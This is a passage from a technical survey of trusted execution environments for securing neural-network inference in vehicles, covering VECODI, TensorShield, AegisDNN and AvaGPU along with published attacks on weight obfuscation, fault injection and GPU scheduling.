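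The third environment also reduced the code in the Secure World. The four Secure World functions that run VECODI after the factory set-up total 1,523 lines, 95.64 per cent fewer than the 34,865 lines of a version that runs all the inference there. Kiri and colleagues wrote that version to represent earlier designs. Neither count appears to include Trusted Firmware-M, the open-source software that runs the board's Secure World and on which VECODI depends, so the whole trusted computing base shrank by less than 95.64 per cent.

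VECODI also reports attacks on its own prototype, with one test for each type of attack. Normal World code tried to read the secret weights and to overwrite the protected program, and the hardware blocked both. The device also rejected a repeated request, a request beyond the limit and a forged model identifier. These tests show that the mechanisms work as intended against the attacks their designers anticipated. VECODI's security argument is informal. The 2019 system by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues has stronger evidence, because they used software to prove that the design of its hardware monitor meets its specification.

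### Why less Secure World code is better

An attacker who could trigger a memory error in an inference library in the Secure World might steal the key that signs the tokens and use it to sign any output. In VECODI, the same error would expose the third environment but not the signing key.

This matters because recent findings suggest that Secure World software is not reliably free of errors. In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested trusted applications from Android phones, which are programs that run on top of a Secure World's operating system. They sent large numbers of automatically generated inputs to 30 of these applications and found 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 of them. Such errors survive partly because outsiders can't easily test this software. It is closed-source, and the phone runs only signed code in its Secure World, so the researchers had to build an emulator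 first.

Some of the trouble comes from the interfaces between the Normal and Secure Worlds. Many trusted applications use a standard interface that relies on each developer to check the type of data the Normal World sends. *GlobalConfusion*, a study of 14,777 trusted applications, found that developers easily forget this check, and that the omission usually lets an attacker read and write memory at will. *MATEE* (2026) reports that two commercial systems, QSEE and Kinibi, only partly defend against attacks in which a malicious program guesses the identifier of memory that another program shares with the Secure World.

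Phones are not cars, but Trusted Firmware-M, which VECODI uses directly, has had similar problems:

- Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-9* (2025) describes a missing length check in the code that installs updates, which could make it write outside its assigned memory.
- Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-10* (2026) reports that the firmware accepted memory addresses from the Normal World without checking them, on two families of chips.
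- Trusted Firmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-11* (2026) concerns a flaw on one platform that could let an update bypass the check against installing older versions.

The developers have published a fix for each. The two flaws from 2026 do not affect VECODI's board, and the one from 2025 affects only systems that use an optional update component, which Kiri and colleagues do not mention using. Still, all three flaws were in code that a design like VECODI has to assume is correct. A smaller trusted computing base has fewer places for such errors and is easier to review thoroughly, though a single missing check in 1,523 lines could be just as damaging.

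### What the proof takes for granted

Kiri and colleagues assume that the Secure World has no vulnerabilities and that secure boot has loaded the right code into it. Their threat model excludes side-channel and fault-injection attacks. If an attacker used one to extract the signing key, no later token from that device could be trusted.

They also trust the model's provider to have written *F* correctly, so that it reads the right camera with the right settings, runs the network properly and does not leak the weights. This trust is reasonable when a carmaker is protecting its own product, but *F* contains a whole inference library, and Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that the provider may make mistakes. If attackers take over *F* through such a mistake, they can produce a false output and still obtain a valid token, because the code in memory is the approved code.

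Other techniques address part of this problem. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) distinguishes control-flow attestation, which records the path a program took through its instructions, from data-flow attestation, which also detects attacks that corrupt data without changing that path. Either would have to be added to a proof of execution, which would increase overhead.

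Denial of service is also out of scope. Malware in the Normal World can block a request or its reply. This is less serious for proofs than for secrecy or braking, because the verifier can detect that no valid token has arrived. A driving computer could treat a missing token like a broken camera and slow the car down, but it would need a deadline for the token to arrive and another camera or sensor to rely on in the meantime.

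### A valid token for an empty road

Suppose the car at dusk had a camera module with VECODI, and the module reported no pedestrian and supplied a valid token. If the assumptions hold, the token establishes that:

- the carmaker's approved program ran from beginning to end on this particular module;
- it used the model with the approved identifier;
- it read its image through the camera's interface, and malware in the Normal World did not supply a different one;
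- "no pedestrian" is the output of that run, and nobody changed it before it reached the verifier;
- the output answers the current request and does not come from an earlier, empty street.

This rules out several explanations for the failure to brake, including malware that overwrote the answer and an attacker who swapped the weights, but not a random memory fault. The device checks the program and model against the hash when it sets up the environment, and the token contains only the model's identifier. If a bit in the decrypted weights flipped after that check, the answer could change and the token would still be valid.

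The token also contains no clock time. The verifier can tell that the run happened between the time it sent the request and the time it received the reply, but it has to decide whether the answer came soon enough.

Most importantly, the token cannot show whether a pedestrian was there. A network that fails to recognise a person in a dark coat produces the same kind of token as one that correctly detects no one on an empty road. The verifier cannot repeat the calculation because it does not have the frame. A carmaker could have *F* include a hash of the frame in its output and store the frame separately. An investigator could then confirm which image the network had processed, and look at it. VECODI does not do this, and storing the frames would reduce the privacy it is meant to provide.

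### The distance to a driving computer

VECODI's prototype takes 1.39 seconds to classify one small image and sign the result, in which time a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 19 metres. A faster chip would shorten the delay, but the faster chips in cars also differ from the prototype's microcontroller in ways that affect the security argument.

VECODI protects the weights during a run by making sure that nothing else is running, which is possible on a chip with a single core. Tesla's Turbo Neo has twenty cores, so switching off interrupts on one would not stop malware on another from reading the weights.

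*OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) had already solved this on an Arm development board with a phone-class chip. The system takes one core away from the main operating system and uses TrustZone's address controller to reserve memory for that core. The Secure World reads the microphone and passes the sound to the program on that core, which recognised spoken keywords in real time. The vendor can stop further use by withholding the decryption key, for example when a licence expires. The system attests the program before sending it the model, but unlike VECODI, it does not sign each result.

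Larger chips also need more Secure World software. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, count 192,114 lines in the trusted firmware of a typical TrustZone system and 242,849 in its trusted operating system, or about 435,000 before adding a feature like VECODI's. The firmware for these larger chips has also had serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48507* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in Trusted Firmware-A. The firmware ignored whether a request came from a Secure or a Non-secure processor, which could have given Non-secure processors access to Secure memory.

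Memory is also a constraint. Xie and colleagues calculate that MobileNet, a lightweight network designed for phones, needs 133.1 megabytes of Secure memory when it runs entirely in the Secure World. OP-TEE, a widely used open-source trusted operating system, provided 16 megabytes. Xie and colleagues enlarged the Secure region on a Raspberry Pi, which leaves less memory for everything else.

The largest difference between VECODI's prototype and a driving computer is the accelerator. The prototype ran the whole network on the processor core, where Secure software could control what else was running. A driving computer runs most of the network on a GPU or NPU, which has its own program and its own access to memory. A proof that covers only the code on the core would show that the core requested an inference and received an answer, but not what the accelerator computed. To match VECODI's guarantee,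 the proof would also have to cover the accelerator's program, the weights it loaded, and the memory through which it returned results.

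## TensorShield and AegisDNN: protecting only some layers of a network

If a network is too large or too slow to run entirely in a TEE, its designers can run only the layers that most need protection inside it and the rest on an ordinary accelerator. TensorShield, a research design from 2025, protects the parts of the network that would most help a thief. AegisDNN, a design from 2021, protects the layers in which a memory error is most likely to change the answer.

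### Why a whole network rarely fits

Babar and Hasan point out in *DeepTrustRT* (2024) that the image classifier VGG-16 needs 528 megabytes of memory while it runs, whereas OP-TEE provides 16 and some systems offer only 8. Developers can reserve more, but the two boards used to test TensorShield had only 32 and 64 megabytes reserved.

Babar and Hasan get around the limit by compressing the network. They remove connections that contribute little, let the remaining weights share a small set of values, and store the result in a compact code. This shrinks VGG-16 from 552 to 11.3 megabytes in storage with little loss of accuracy, although a running network also needs memory for its intermediate results. The layers then run in the Secure World a few at a time. Each entry into the Secure World takes time for setup and copying data, so Babar and Hasan run several layers per entry, even layers from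 different networks. This reduced the number of switches by a factor of up to 11.12. Their tests on a Raspberry Pi included YOLOv3-tiny, a small object detector, so a complete detector can run in the Secure World if it is small enough.

TEEs are limited by more than memory, because they normally cover the processor cores but not the accelerator. Xiang, Wang and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown in *AegisDNN*. AlexNet, an early image classifier, took more than 40 times as long in an SGX enclave as on a GPU. PilotNet, a small network for steering a car, took 4.7 times as long. Processor cores do this arithmetic more slowly than a GPU, and the hardware must also encrypt and check the enclave's memory. The chip had only 128 megabytes of enclave memory, so large networks constantly moved data in and out. Newer SGX chips have far more, but they still run the network on processor cores.

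Sharing the enclave memory also makes delays unpredictable. Xiang and colleagues ran a program that used 30 megabytes of it alongside one that used 200 megabytes. The smaller program took 3.7 times as long on average as it did alone, and 120 times as long in the worst case. A car's computer runs several networks at once, and its designers have to plan for the worst case.

### Accelerators with their own protection

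The most direct solution is to extend the TEE to the accelerator. In 2021, Xiang and colleagues wrote that no available hardware could do this. Some data-centre GPUs now can, through a feature called confidential computing. However, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature support is largely confined to Nvidia's recent server chips, and that much of the hardware in use has none. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *TensorShield* that Nvidia's H100 needs special hardware and targets cloud servers. Researchers have proposed TEEs for the GPUs in Arm devices, but those are research designs. The TEE.fail attack showed that even in a data centre, the protection depends on the processor next to the GPU.

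Tesla's NPU appears to keep the decrypted weights in its own secure memory, which shows that a carmaker can protect part of an accelerator's work. If the accelerator has no protection at all, the carmaker has to decide which parts of the network to expose to it.

### What a thief can do with the exposed layers

Companies often build a private network by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can find the same public model, or one with the same architecture. They also assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, knows how the defence works, and can query the private network a limited number of times, up to 1 per cent of the size of its training set. The theft then goes as follows:

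1. The attacker starts with the public model.
2. Wherever the private network's weights are exposed, the attacker copies them into the public model.
3. The attacker shows the private network a small set of images and records its answers.
4. The attacker trains the copy on those answers.

Even if a TEE hides every weight, the thief still has the public model and the recorded answers. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, a private network is right 90 per cent of the time, and a thief who sees none of its weights gets a copy that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the TEE hides the wrong weights, the copy may reach 85 per cent. Partial shielding aims to keep the copy's accuracy close to 60 per cent while leaving as much of the network as possible outside the TEE.

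Earlier designs chose which layers to shield by position. DarkneTZ shields the last layers, and Serdab shields the first. On the common classifier ResNet-18, trained to sort small pictures into 100 classes, DarkneTZ shielded more than 85 per cent of the weights and still failed to stop the theft. TensorShield shielded about 8 per cent of the weights and achieved protection comparable to full shielding.

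### How TensorShield selects what to hide

TensorShield works with tensors, which are arrays of weights. A layer can contain several, so the TEE can shield part of a layer. Each tensor *k* receives a score:

*I*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ) Δ*w*ᵢ × (1 − cos(*a*_private, *a*_public))

The part before the multiplication sign estimates how much the tensor's weights helped the network learn. *L* is the network's error in training, Δ*w*ᵢ is the latest change to weight *i*, and the derivative indicates how strongly that weight affects the error. Dividing by *n*, the number of weights in the tensor, stops large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size.

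The term in brackets compares the private network with the public one. For each tensor, the Grad-CAM method produces a map (*a*) of the image regions that matter most to the decision. If the private and public maps are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the term equals 0.05 and the score is low even for an important tensor. Hiding that tensor would add little protection, because the thief can get much the same information from the public model.

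Sun and colleagues then simulate the theft with the highest-scoring tensors shielded, and look for the smallest set that keeps the thief's accuracy within about one percentage point of what it would be under full shielding. A complete simulation takes about 100 passes through the data. They found that the thief's early progress predicts the final result, so they can stop after at most 20.

The network's intermediate results can also reveal whether a particular image was in its training data. TensorShield masks those results with random numbers, but only at points where the network behaves measurably differently on training images than on new ones.

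Finally, the system assigns each shielded tensor's calculations to the TEE or the GPU. Small calculations run on the processor inside the TEE. For large ones, it can be faster to disguise the weights, send them to the unprotected GPU, and undo the disguise in the result inside the TEE.

### How well it works

On a phone-class development board, TensorShield ran on average 4.32 times (at most 16.89 times) as fast as Occlumency, which keeps the whole network in the TEE. It ran on average 5.85 times (at most 25.35 times) as fast as GroupCover, which disguises all the weights it sends to the GPU. An attacker's copy of the model was 1.03 times as accurate as under full shielding, so the exposed weights gave the attacker almost no advantage.

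These speed-ups are measured against slow alternatives. On the largest images in the test, ResNet-18 took 0.863 seconds with TensorShield and 3.821 seconds with Occlumency. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 12 metres in 0.863 seconds. A driving computer would be much faster than the test board, but a pedestrian detector does more work than the classifiers tested.

The security result depends on the choice of attack. Sun and colleagues used Knockoff Nets, an established method of model theft, both to select the tensors and to set up their tests. A different attack might extract more from the exposed weights. They also assume that the system detects any tampering with the weights or the results, so TensorShield itself does not protect the detection of the pedestrian at dusk if malware changes what the GPU returns.

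### Attacks on disguised weights

Many designs send disguised weights to the GPU, and TensorShield does so for its larger calculations. Suppose *X* is the input to a layer and *W* its weights. The TEE releases a disguised version of *W*, the GPU multiplies *X* by it, and the TEE corrects the result to get *XW*. Adding a full matrix *R* of random numbers to *W* would hide it well, but the TEE would then have to compute *XR* and subtract it, which takes as much work as computing *XW* directly. Designers therefore use disguises that are easy to undo, such as shuffling the columns of *W* and multiplying each one by a secret factor.

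These operations leave the direction of each column unchanged. For example, multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which is longer but points the same way. Fine-tuning also tends to change directions only slightly. Wang and colleagues used this in a 2025 attack called ArrowMatch, according to Liu and colleagues. The attack undoes the shuffling by matching each disguised column to the column of the public model that points nearly the same way.

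The same researchers proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns each column *w*ᵢ into

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

before shuffling. The factors *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ differ from column to column, but the secret vector *v* is the same for all of them. Adding *v* changes the directions, and ArrowMatch then does little better than a thief who has never seen the weights.

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues broke this defence too. Because every column contains some amount of *v*, a standard matrix calculation can find the direction they share. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights, so that the columns match again. It recovered at least 99.92 per cent of the correct pairings without querying the private network. The reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs.

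ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues object that the argument goes in the wrong direction. A valid proof would show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors, but the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak to resemble that problem.

Adding more secret directions helps somewhat. With 512 of them, the reconstructed copy of a text classifier agreed with the original only 48.05 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would on a task with two answers. But the TEE has to correct for each added direction, which uses up some of the time the GPU was meant to save.

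In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues described a broader attack, Collapse, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They showed that seven published disguises draw on the same four basic operations. Six use one operation each, and ArrowCloak combines three. The researchers tested Collapse on five of the seven. The stolen copies were right about 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.5 per cent for copies made by a thief without the disguised weights and 91.1 per cent for those made with full access. Changing the disguise regularly is a common precaution, but it gives the attacker several disguised versions of the same weights, which Collapse compares.

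Zhou and colleagues also propose a new disguise that mixes the rows and columns. It reduced the thief's average accuracy to about 62 per cent and took a similar amount of time. They tested it only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that it would resist an attack designed for it. The result is weak evidence that the new disguise will last, because ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was built to stop.

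*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a different shortcut. Some designs add random noise to the data they send to the GPU and later subtract its effect. To save time, the TEE prepares a small set of noise vectors in advance and blends them differently for each run. An attacker who records enough runs can work out the patterns that make up the noise and remove them. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

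None of these attacks targeted TensorShield, and none was tried on a pedestrian detector. The closest model attacked was an image segmentation network, which labels the parts of a picture. ArrowRevelio's copy of it matched the original's output 98.35 per cent of the time. ArrowRevelio and Collapse also need the public model from which the private one was derived. If a carmaker trains its detector from scratch, they have no such model to compare it with, but this does not protect the detector from Saini and colleagues' attack, which needs no public model.

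Disguising only some of the weights can also show an attacker which ones the designers considered worth hiding. *MirageNet* (2026), a newer design that combines a TEE with a GPU, points out that a network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and that disguised weights stand out from it.

Another approach keeps private knowledge out of the exposed weights from the start, so they don't need to be disguised. TEESlice leaves a public model unchanged, adds small slices to it, and trains only the slices, which stay in the TEE. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists MirrorNet, which keeps a separate branch of the network in the TEE. Sun and colleagues point out that TEESlice requires a special form of training, while TensorShield works on a network that is already trained. This requirement matters less to a carmaker that trains its own detector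 and can plan for the split.

### What a flipped bit can do

An attacker who cannot read the weights may still be able to corrupt them. In a rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, even though the program has no permission to write there. Researchers have also flipped bits with lasers.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it changes. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and a weight that large can overwhelm everything else in its layer. Networks that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are more robust because a flip cannot change a weight so drastically. But Xiang and colleagues cite a carefully aimed attack that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits.

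AegisDNN was an early attempt to protect a network from such faults while still meeting its deadlines. It used SGX, whose hardware checked that nobody had changed the enclave's memory. Xiang and colleagues thought the method could also work with TrustZone, but software would then have to do the checking, probably more slowly.

### How AegisDNN selected its layers

The researchers ran each layer many times on the GPU and in the enclave, and recorded its longest running time in each. They then flipped bits in the layer's weights or input and counted how often the network's top answer changed. They called such a change a silent data corruption, because the program finishes with no sign of an error.

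Layers differed widely in how sensitive they were to faults and how much time it took to protect them. In AlexNet, faults in the weights of layer 19 changed the answer in 39 per cent of trials, and running that layer in the enclave added 262 milliseconds. Layer 17 was much less sensitive, at 9 per cent, but running it in the enclave added 1,184 milliseconds. More than half of AlexNet's 22 layers had an error rate close to zero, so protecting them would have achieved almost nothing.

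The effect of protecting several layers together is harder to measure. AlexNet's 22 layers allow about 4.2 million combinations, and testing all of them would have taken an estimated 33 years. Xiang and colleagues tested 1,024 random combinations and fitted a linear formula that predicts the error rate of the rest. The formula assumes that placing neighbouring layers in the enclave adds extra protection, because data passing between them never leaves protected memory.

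A method called dynamic programming then searched for the fastest combination that kept the error rate below a set limit. It solves the problem for short stretches of the network and reuses those answers for longer ones. Let *U*(*i*, *j*) be the shortest time for layers *i* to *j* when one unbroken block of them is in the enclave. Then

*U*(*i*, *j*) = min { *g*ᵢ + *U*(*i* + 1, *j*), *U*(*i*, *j* − 1) + *g*ⱼ, *E*(*i*, *j*) }

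where *g* is a layer's time on the GPU. The program can leave layer *i* on the GPU, leave layer *j* on the GPU, or put the whole stretch in the enclave, which takes time *E*(*i*, *j*) including copying data in and out. If the last option would break the error limit, the program treats its time as infinite. To allow several separate blocks, it divides the stretch in two, combines the stored answers for both parts, and checks the error limit again.

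After finding a solution for each network, the program checks whether all of them together fit into the available time. If time is left over, it protects more layers. In a test with two networks, this took 80 milliseconds, while trying every combination took 508 seconds and found a solution of practically the same quality.

### What AegisDNN achieved

The main test imitated a self-driving car with seven tasks that involved reading signs, steering and classifying objects, with deadlines between 30 and 300 milliseconds. When random faults hit one bit in a million, about 18 per cent of answers on an unprotected GPU differed from the fault-free answer. AegisDNN reduced this to about 2 per cent, which appears to be the 88.8 per cent reduction the paper highlights. When the faults hit the most sensitive bits, AegisDNN reduced the share of wrong answers from about 42 to 7 per cent.

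Across the tests, AegisDNN missed between 0 and 1.7 per cent of its deadlines. With every layer in the enclave, the networks gave the right answers but missed at least 96.5 per cent of their deadlines. A simpler version that protected the most sensitive layers without regard to time also missed about 97 per cent in the main test.

Soft deadlines, which a task may occasionally miss, were easier to meet than guaranteed ones. To guarantee all seven deadlines, Xiang and colleagues had to relax three of them, one from 50 to 100 milliseconds. Their analysis excludes attacks that delay the computation, such as an operating system withholding processor time.

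An error rate of 7 per cent would still be high for a pedestrian detector. A flipped weight can also stay flipped until the computer reloads the weights, so the same mistake could recur in frame after frame. AegisDNN's figures apply only to limited numbers of flipped bits, not to malware that replaces the detector's list with an empty one after the network has finished.

### A network with three layers

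An invented example shows how the best selection depends on the deadline. For simplicity, the layers' error rates add up, and putting neighbouring layers in the enclave together saves nothing. The last column gives the similarity between the private and public versions of each layer.

| Layer | Time on GPU | Time in enclave | Wrong answers if exposed to faults | Similarity to public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
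| A | 2 ms | 6 ms | 5% | 0.95 |
| B | 2 ms | 12 ms | 8% | 0.30 |
| C | 2 ms | 22 ms | 12% | 0.98 |

There are eight ways to protect this network:

| Layers in enclave | Total time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ms | 25% |
| A | 10 ms | 20% |
| B | 16 ms | 17% |
| A and B | 20 ms | 12% |
| C | 26 ms | 13% |
| A and C | 30 ms | 8% |
| B and C | 36 ms | 5% |
| All | 40 ms | 0% |

With a deadline of 20 milliseconds, the best layers to protect are A and B. Layer C is the most sensitive to faults, but protecting it takes too long even on its own. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, which makes A and C the best choice. At 36 milliseconds, the best choice is B and C. Layer B is therefore worth protecting at 20 and 36 milliseconds but not at 33. If the carmaker also requires an error rate of at most 10 per cent, no selection meets both that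 limit and the 20-millisecond deadline, so the carmaker needs a faster chip or a smaller network.

If all three layers matter equally to the network's learning, TensorShield's score depends only on how far each differs from the public model. The scores are 0.05 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.02 for C, so for secrecy the carmaker would hide B. To guard against faults with a 33-millisecond deadline, it would protect A and C instead. The choices differ because a flipped bit can ruin even a layer that anyone can download, while a layer that holds much private knowledge may tolerate faults well.

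Keeping the weights secret can still make some fault attacks harder. An attacker needs to know the weights to find the most damaging bits, and for AlexNet that search took 150 hours for a single image. An attacker who doesn't know the weights has to flip bits at random, which in the main test caused less than half as many wrong answers on the unprotected GPU as targeted flips did. But if the carmaker fine-tuned a public model, an attacker could search that model instead, and some of the sensitive bits may be the same.

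### Checking the GPU's answers

A different way to protect integrity is to let the GPU do the work and test whether it did so correctly. Two later designs, Soter and TSQP, hide questions with known answers among the real data. As Saini and colleagues describe Soter, the TEE prepares ten test inputs *m*₁ to *m*₁₀ in advance and computes the correct result *F*(*m*ᵢ) for each. For every run it blends them with fresh random factors *α*ᵢ into a new test input. Because the calculation *F* is linear, the TEE can work out the expected answer cheaply:

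*F*(Σ *α*ᵢ*m*ᵢ) = Σ *α*ᵢ*F*(*m*ᵢ)

If the GPU returns anything else, the TEE knows that someone has tampered with the calculation.

Saini and colleagues found that this check has the same weakness as noise prepared in advance. Every test input is a blend of the same ten vectors, unlike real camera data. By comparing data from several runs, an attacker can learn to recognise the test inputs by what they have in common. Malware in control of the GPU could then return correct results for the test inputs and falsify everything else. In the car at dusk, it could erase the pedestrian from the detector's calculations and still pass every check.

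Saini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on language models, but it exploits how the tests are built, so it is not specific to those models. A completely new test input for each run would remove the pattern, but the TEE would then have to compute the expected answer itself, which is the slow calculation it offloads to the GPU.

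## AvaGPU: meeting deadlines when the operating system is hostile

A detector can recognise a pedestrian and still fail if its answer arrives too late. Until the planner receives a new list of objects, it uses the old one, so if the street was empty a moment ago, the car maintains its speed. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 1.4 metres in every tenth of a second. In a real-time system, a result counts as correct only if it has the right value and arrives before its deadline.

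Unlike most TEEs, AvaGPU, a research system from 2023, is designed to guarantee that programs using a GPU get their results on time, even when malware controls the operating system.

### Why an enclave can be late

SGX and TDX leave the operating system or hypervisor in charge of processor time, so a hostile one can keep a protected program waiting. An SGX enclave may not detect the delay, because it normally gets the time from the operating system too. Yuhala and colleagues mention that some SGX platforms offer a trusted time service instead, though it is slower and less precise, and that a TDX virtual machine can read the time from a counter inside its protected environment. A program with a reliable clock can detect that it is late, but it still can't get itself back onto the processor.

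Yuhala and colleagues also measured how late programs run when nobody is attacking them. Their test asks the operating system to wake a program at a set time and records how long after that time the program actually starts. Each test lasted an hour on four cores. These were the longest delays:

| Setup | Idle machine | Machine under heavy memory load |
|---|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.02 ms | 7.8 ms |
| SGX enclave | 1.7 ms | 1,113 s |
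| Ordinary virtual machine | 990 ms | 1,317 ms |
| TDX virtual machine | 50 ms | 999 ms |

The 1,113-second delay (more than 18 minutes) is an extreme case. Yuhala and colleagues suspect that the load pushed the enclave's data out of protected memory. In a different SGX setup, the same kind of load made the program miss a wake-up, but with a load small enough to fit in enclave memory, the longest delay was 2.9 milliseconds. The TDX figures are also hard to interpret because even the ordinary virtual machine had delays of about a second, which the researchers could not explain.

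The tests used Intel server chips and were aimed at industrial systems such as power grids, so the measured delays do not apply to a car. They do show that the average delay is a poor guide to the worst case. On the idle machine, the SGX program started 0.017 milliseconds late on average, but its longest delay was almost a hundred times that.

### Reserving a timer for the Secure World

TrustZone gives designers more options because they can reserve hardware for Secure software. Newer Arm processors include a timer whose interrupts go directly to the Secure World. When the timer fires, the core switches to Secure software whatever Linux is doing, so Linux no longer controls when the Secure World runs. Designers can also reserve a sensor for the Secure World so that Linux cannot switch it off.

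RT-TEE, an earlier system from the research group behind AvaGPU, builds on these features. It uses the secure timer to control how much processor time each program gets, as Zhang, Lou and colleagues describe in *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems*. A small scheduler in the Secure World divides the time between the two worlds, and each world then divides its share among its own programs. A monitor blocks harmful requests to devices. Because complete device drivers are too large to trust, critical programs use cut-down versions.

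RT-TEE covers only the processor cores, however, and a pedestrian detector does most of its work on the GPU.

### Priority inversion on a GPU

A GPU's driver has its own scheduler, which has no information about how urgent the programs on the processor cores are. Software also cannot pause a task on a mainstream GPU once it has started. This can lead to priority inversion, in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one.

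Suppose a task that compresses images starts on the GPU at 0 milliseconds and needs 60 milliseconds to run. A camera frame arrives at 10 milliseconds. The detector needs 12 milliseconds to process it and has to finish by the 60-millisecond mark. Suppose also that saving or restoring a task's state takes 1 millisecond.

| Time | If the GPU task cannot pause | If the GPU task can suspend itself |
|---|---|---|
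| 0 ms | Compression starts | Compression starts |
| 10 ms | Frame arrives, detector waits | Frame arrives, compression saves its state |
| 11 ms | Detector waits | Detector starts |
| 23 ms | Detector waits | Detector finishes, compression restores its state |
| 24 ms | Detector waits | Compression resumes |
| 60 ms | Compression finishes, detector starts | Compression is still running |
| 72 ms | Detector finishes 12 ms late | Compression is still running |
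| 74 ms | | Compression finishes |

Many GPUs can also run several tasks at the same time, in which case the unimportant task slows the urgent one instead of blocking it. Malware can cause either problem by sending the GPU a lot of work, but either can also happen without an attacker. Zhang and Mueller's *curtSCHED* describes a car that detects objects and trains a neural network on the same GPU, with no guarantee that the detector finishes on time.

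### How AvaGPU controls the GPU

*Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) presents AvaGPU, which runs on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin. The Orin is a compact computer with twelve Arm cores and a GPU that shares their memory, so it is much closer to a driving computer than VECODI's microcontroller is.

AvaGPU schedules the cores and the GPU together. It divides processor time between the worlds as RT-TEE does. While the processor runs a Secure World program, the GPU gives preference to Secure World tasks. Each GPU task also inherits the priority of the program that submitted it.

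The GPU cannot pause a task, so tasks have to suspend themselves. A modified compiler inserts checks into each task's code, and each check reads a signal from memory. If the scheduler has set the signal, the task saves its registers, stops, and later continues from the same point. Linux can read the signal but not change it. The compiler also makes sure that no task starts more threads than the GPU can run at once, because threads waiting in the hardware's queue cannot suspend themselves.

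Malware could try to submit a GPU task without these checks, so AvaGPU accepts only code with a valid signature from its developer. It makes the code read-only for Linux before checking the signature, which prevents Linux from swapping the code afterwards.

A signed task may still contain a bug that lets an attacker skip the checks while the task runs. AvaGPU does not prevent this, but it can detect when a protected task falls behind. The compiler places progress markers in the protected task, and a secure timer checks whether the task reaches each one on time. If the protected task is late, Secure software kills the task that did not suspend itself. It also suspends all other unprotected GPU tasks until the protected task finishes, in case the attacker has several malicious tasks ready to start one after another.

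More markers mean faster detection but also more time spent on checks. Let *e* be the protected task's normal running time, *g* the longest gap between markers, *n* the number of markers, *c* the time each check takes and *d* the deadline. An attack can delay the task by about one gap before AvaGPU notices, so the designers need

*e* + *g* + *nc* ≤ *d*

Suppose a task runs on the GPU for 30 milliseconds and must finish within 50, and each check takes half a millisecond. With a single marker at the end, the gap is 30 milliseconds and the total is 60.5, which misses the deadline. A second marker halfway through shortens the gap to 15 milliseconds and the total to 46.

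Protected tasks also need a GPU driver that Linux cannot tamper with, but Nvidia's has about 46,000 lines of code, and moving all of it into the Secure World would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. Wang and colleagues instead left most of the driver in Linux and gave the Secure World control of the GPU's settings, its memory tables and the queue from which the GPU reads commands. Linux must request any change to these, and software in the Secure World rejects requests that would affect protected memory. The Secure World operates the hardware by replaying sequences of commands recorded from the original driver and filling in the current addresses. The trusted part of the driver has 5,331 lines, and AvaGPU as a whole adds 7,301 lines to the trusted computing base.

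### The two attack demonstrations

In the first demonstration, the attacker used control of Linux to lower the GPU's clock frequency from 1.3 gigahertz to 115 megahertz. Wang and colleagues ran an object detector, an image classifier and an image compressor, each with a 50-millisecond deadline. The detector's average time rose from 10.6 to 56.2 milliseconds, and the programs missed 85 per cent of their deadlines. With AvaGPU, the Secure World rejected requests to lower the frequency while a protected task was running. The detector took 12.3 milliseconds on average, and all three programs met their deadlines.

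The second demonstration used Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving cars. The researchers wrote five GPU tasks with a deliberate bug, which they exploited to make the tasks run in an endless loop and ignore the signal to suspend themselves. Autoware's detection and tracking of objects had a deadline of 250 milliseconds:

| Situation | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
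| No attack, no AvaGPU | 48 ms | 55 ms |
| Attack, no AvaGPU | 339 ms | 386 ms |
| Attack, with AvaGPU | 57 ms | 65 ms |

Without AvaGPU, even the fastest run under attack took 281 milliseconds, and Autoware lost track of the objects around the vehicle. On average, the attack added about 290 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 4 metres.

Only detection and tracking ran in the Secure World. The simulated sensor data came from the Normal World, so malware there could have delayed it on the way to the detector. Wang and colleagues present AvaGPU as a complement to RT-TEE, whose control over devices would be needed to close this gap. The planner and the connection to the brakes would also need protection, because Linux could otherwise delay the braking command even when the detection arrives on time.

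### Overhead and real-time results

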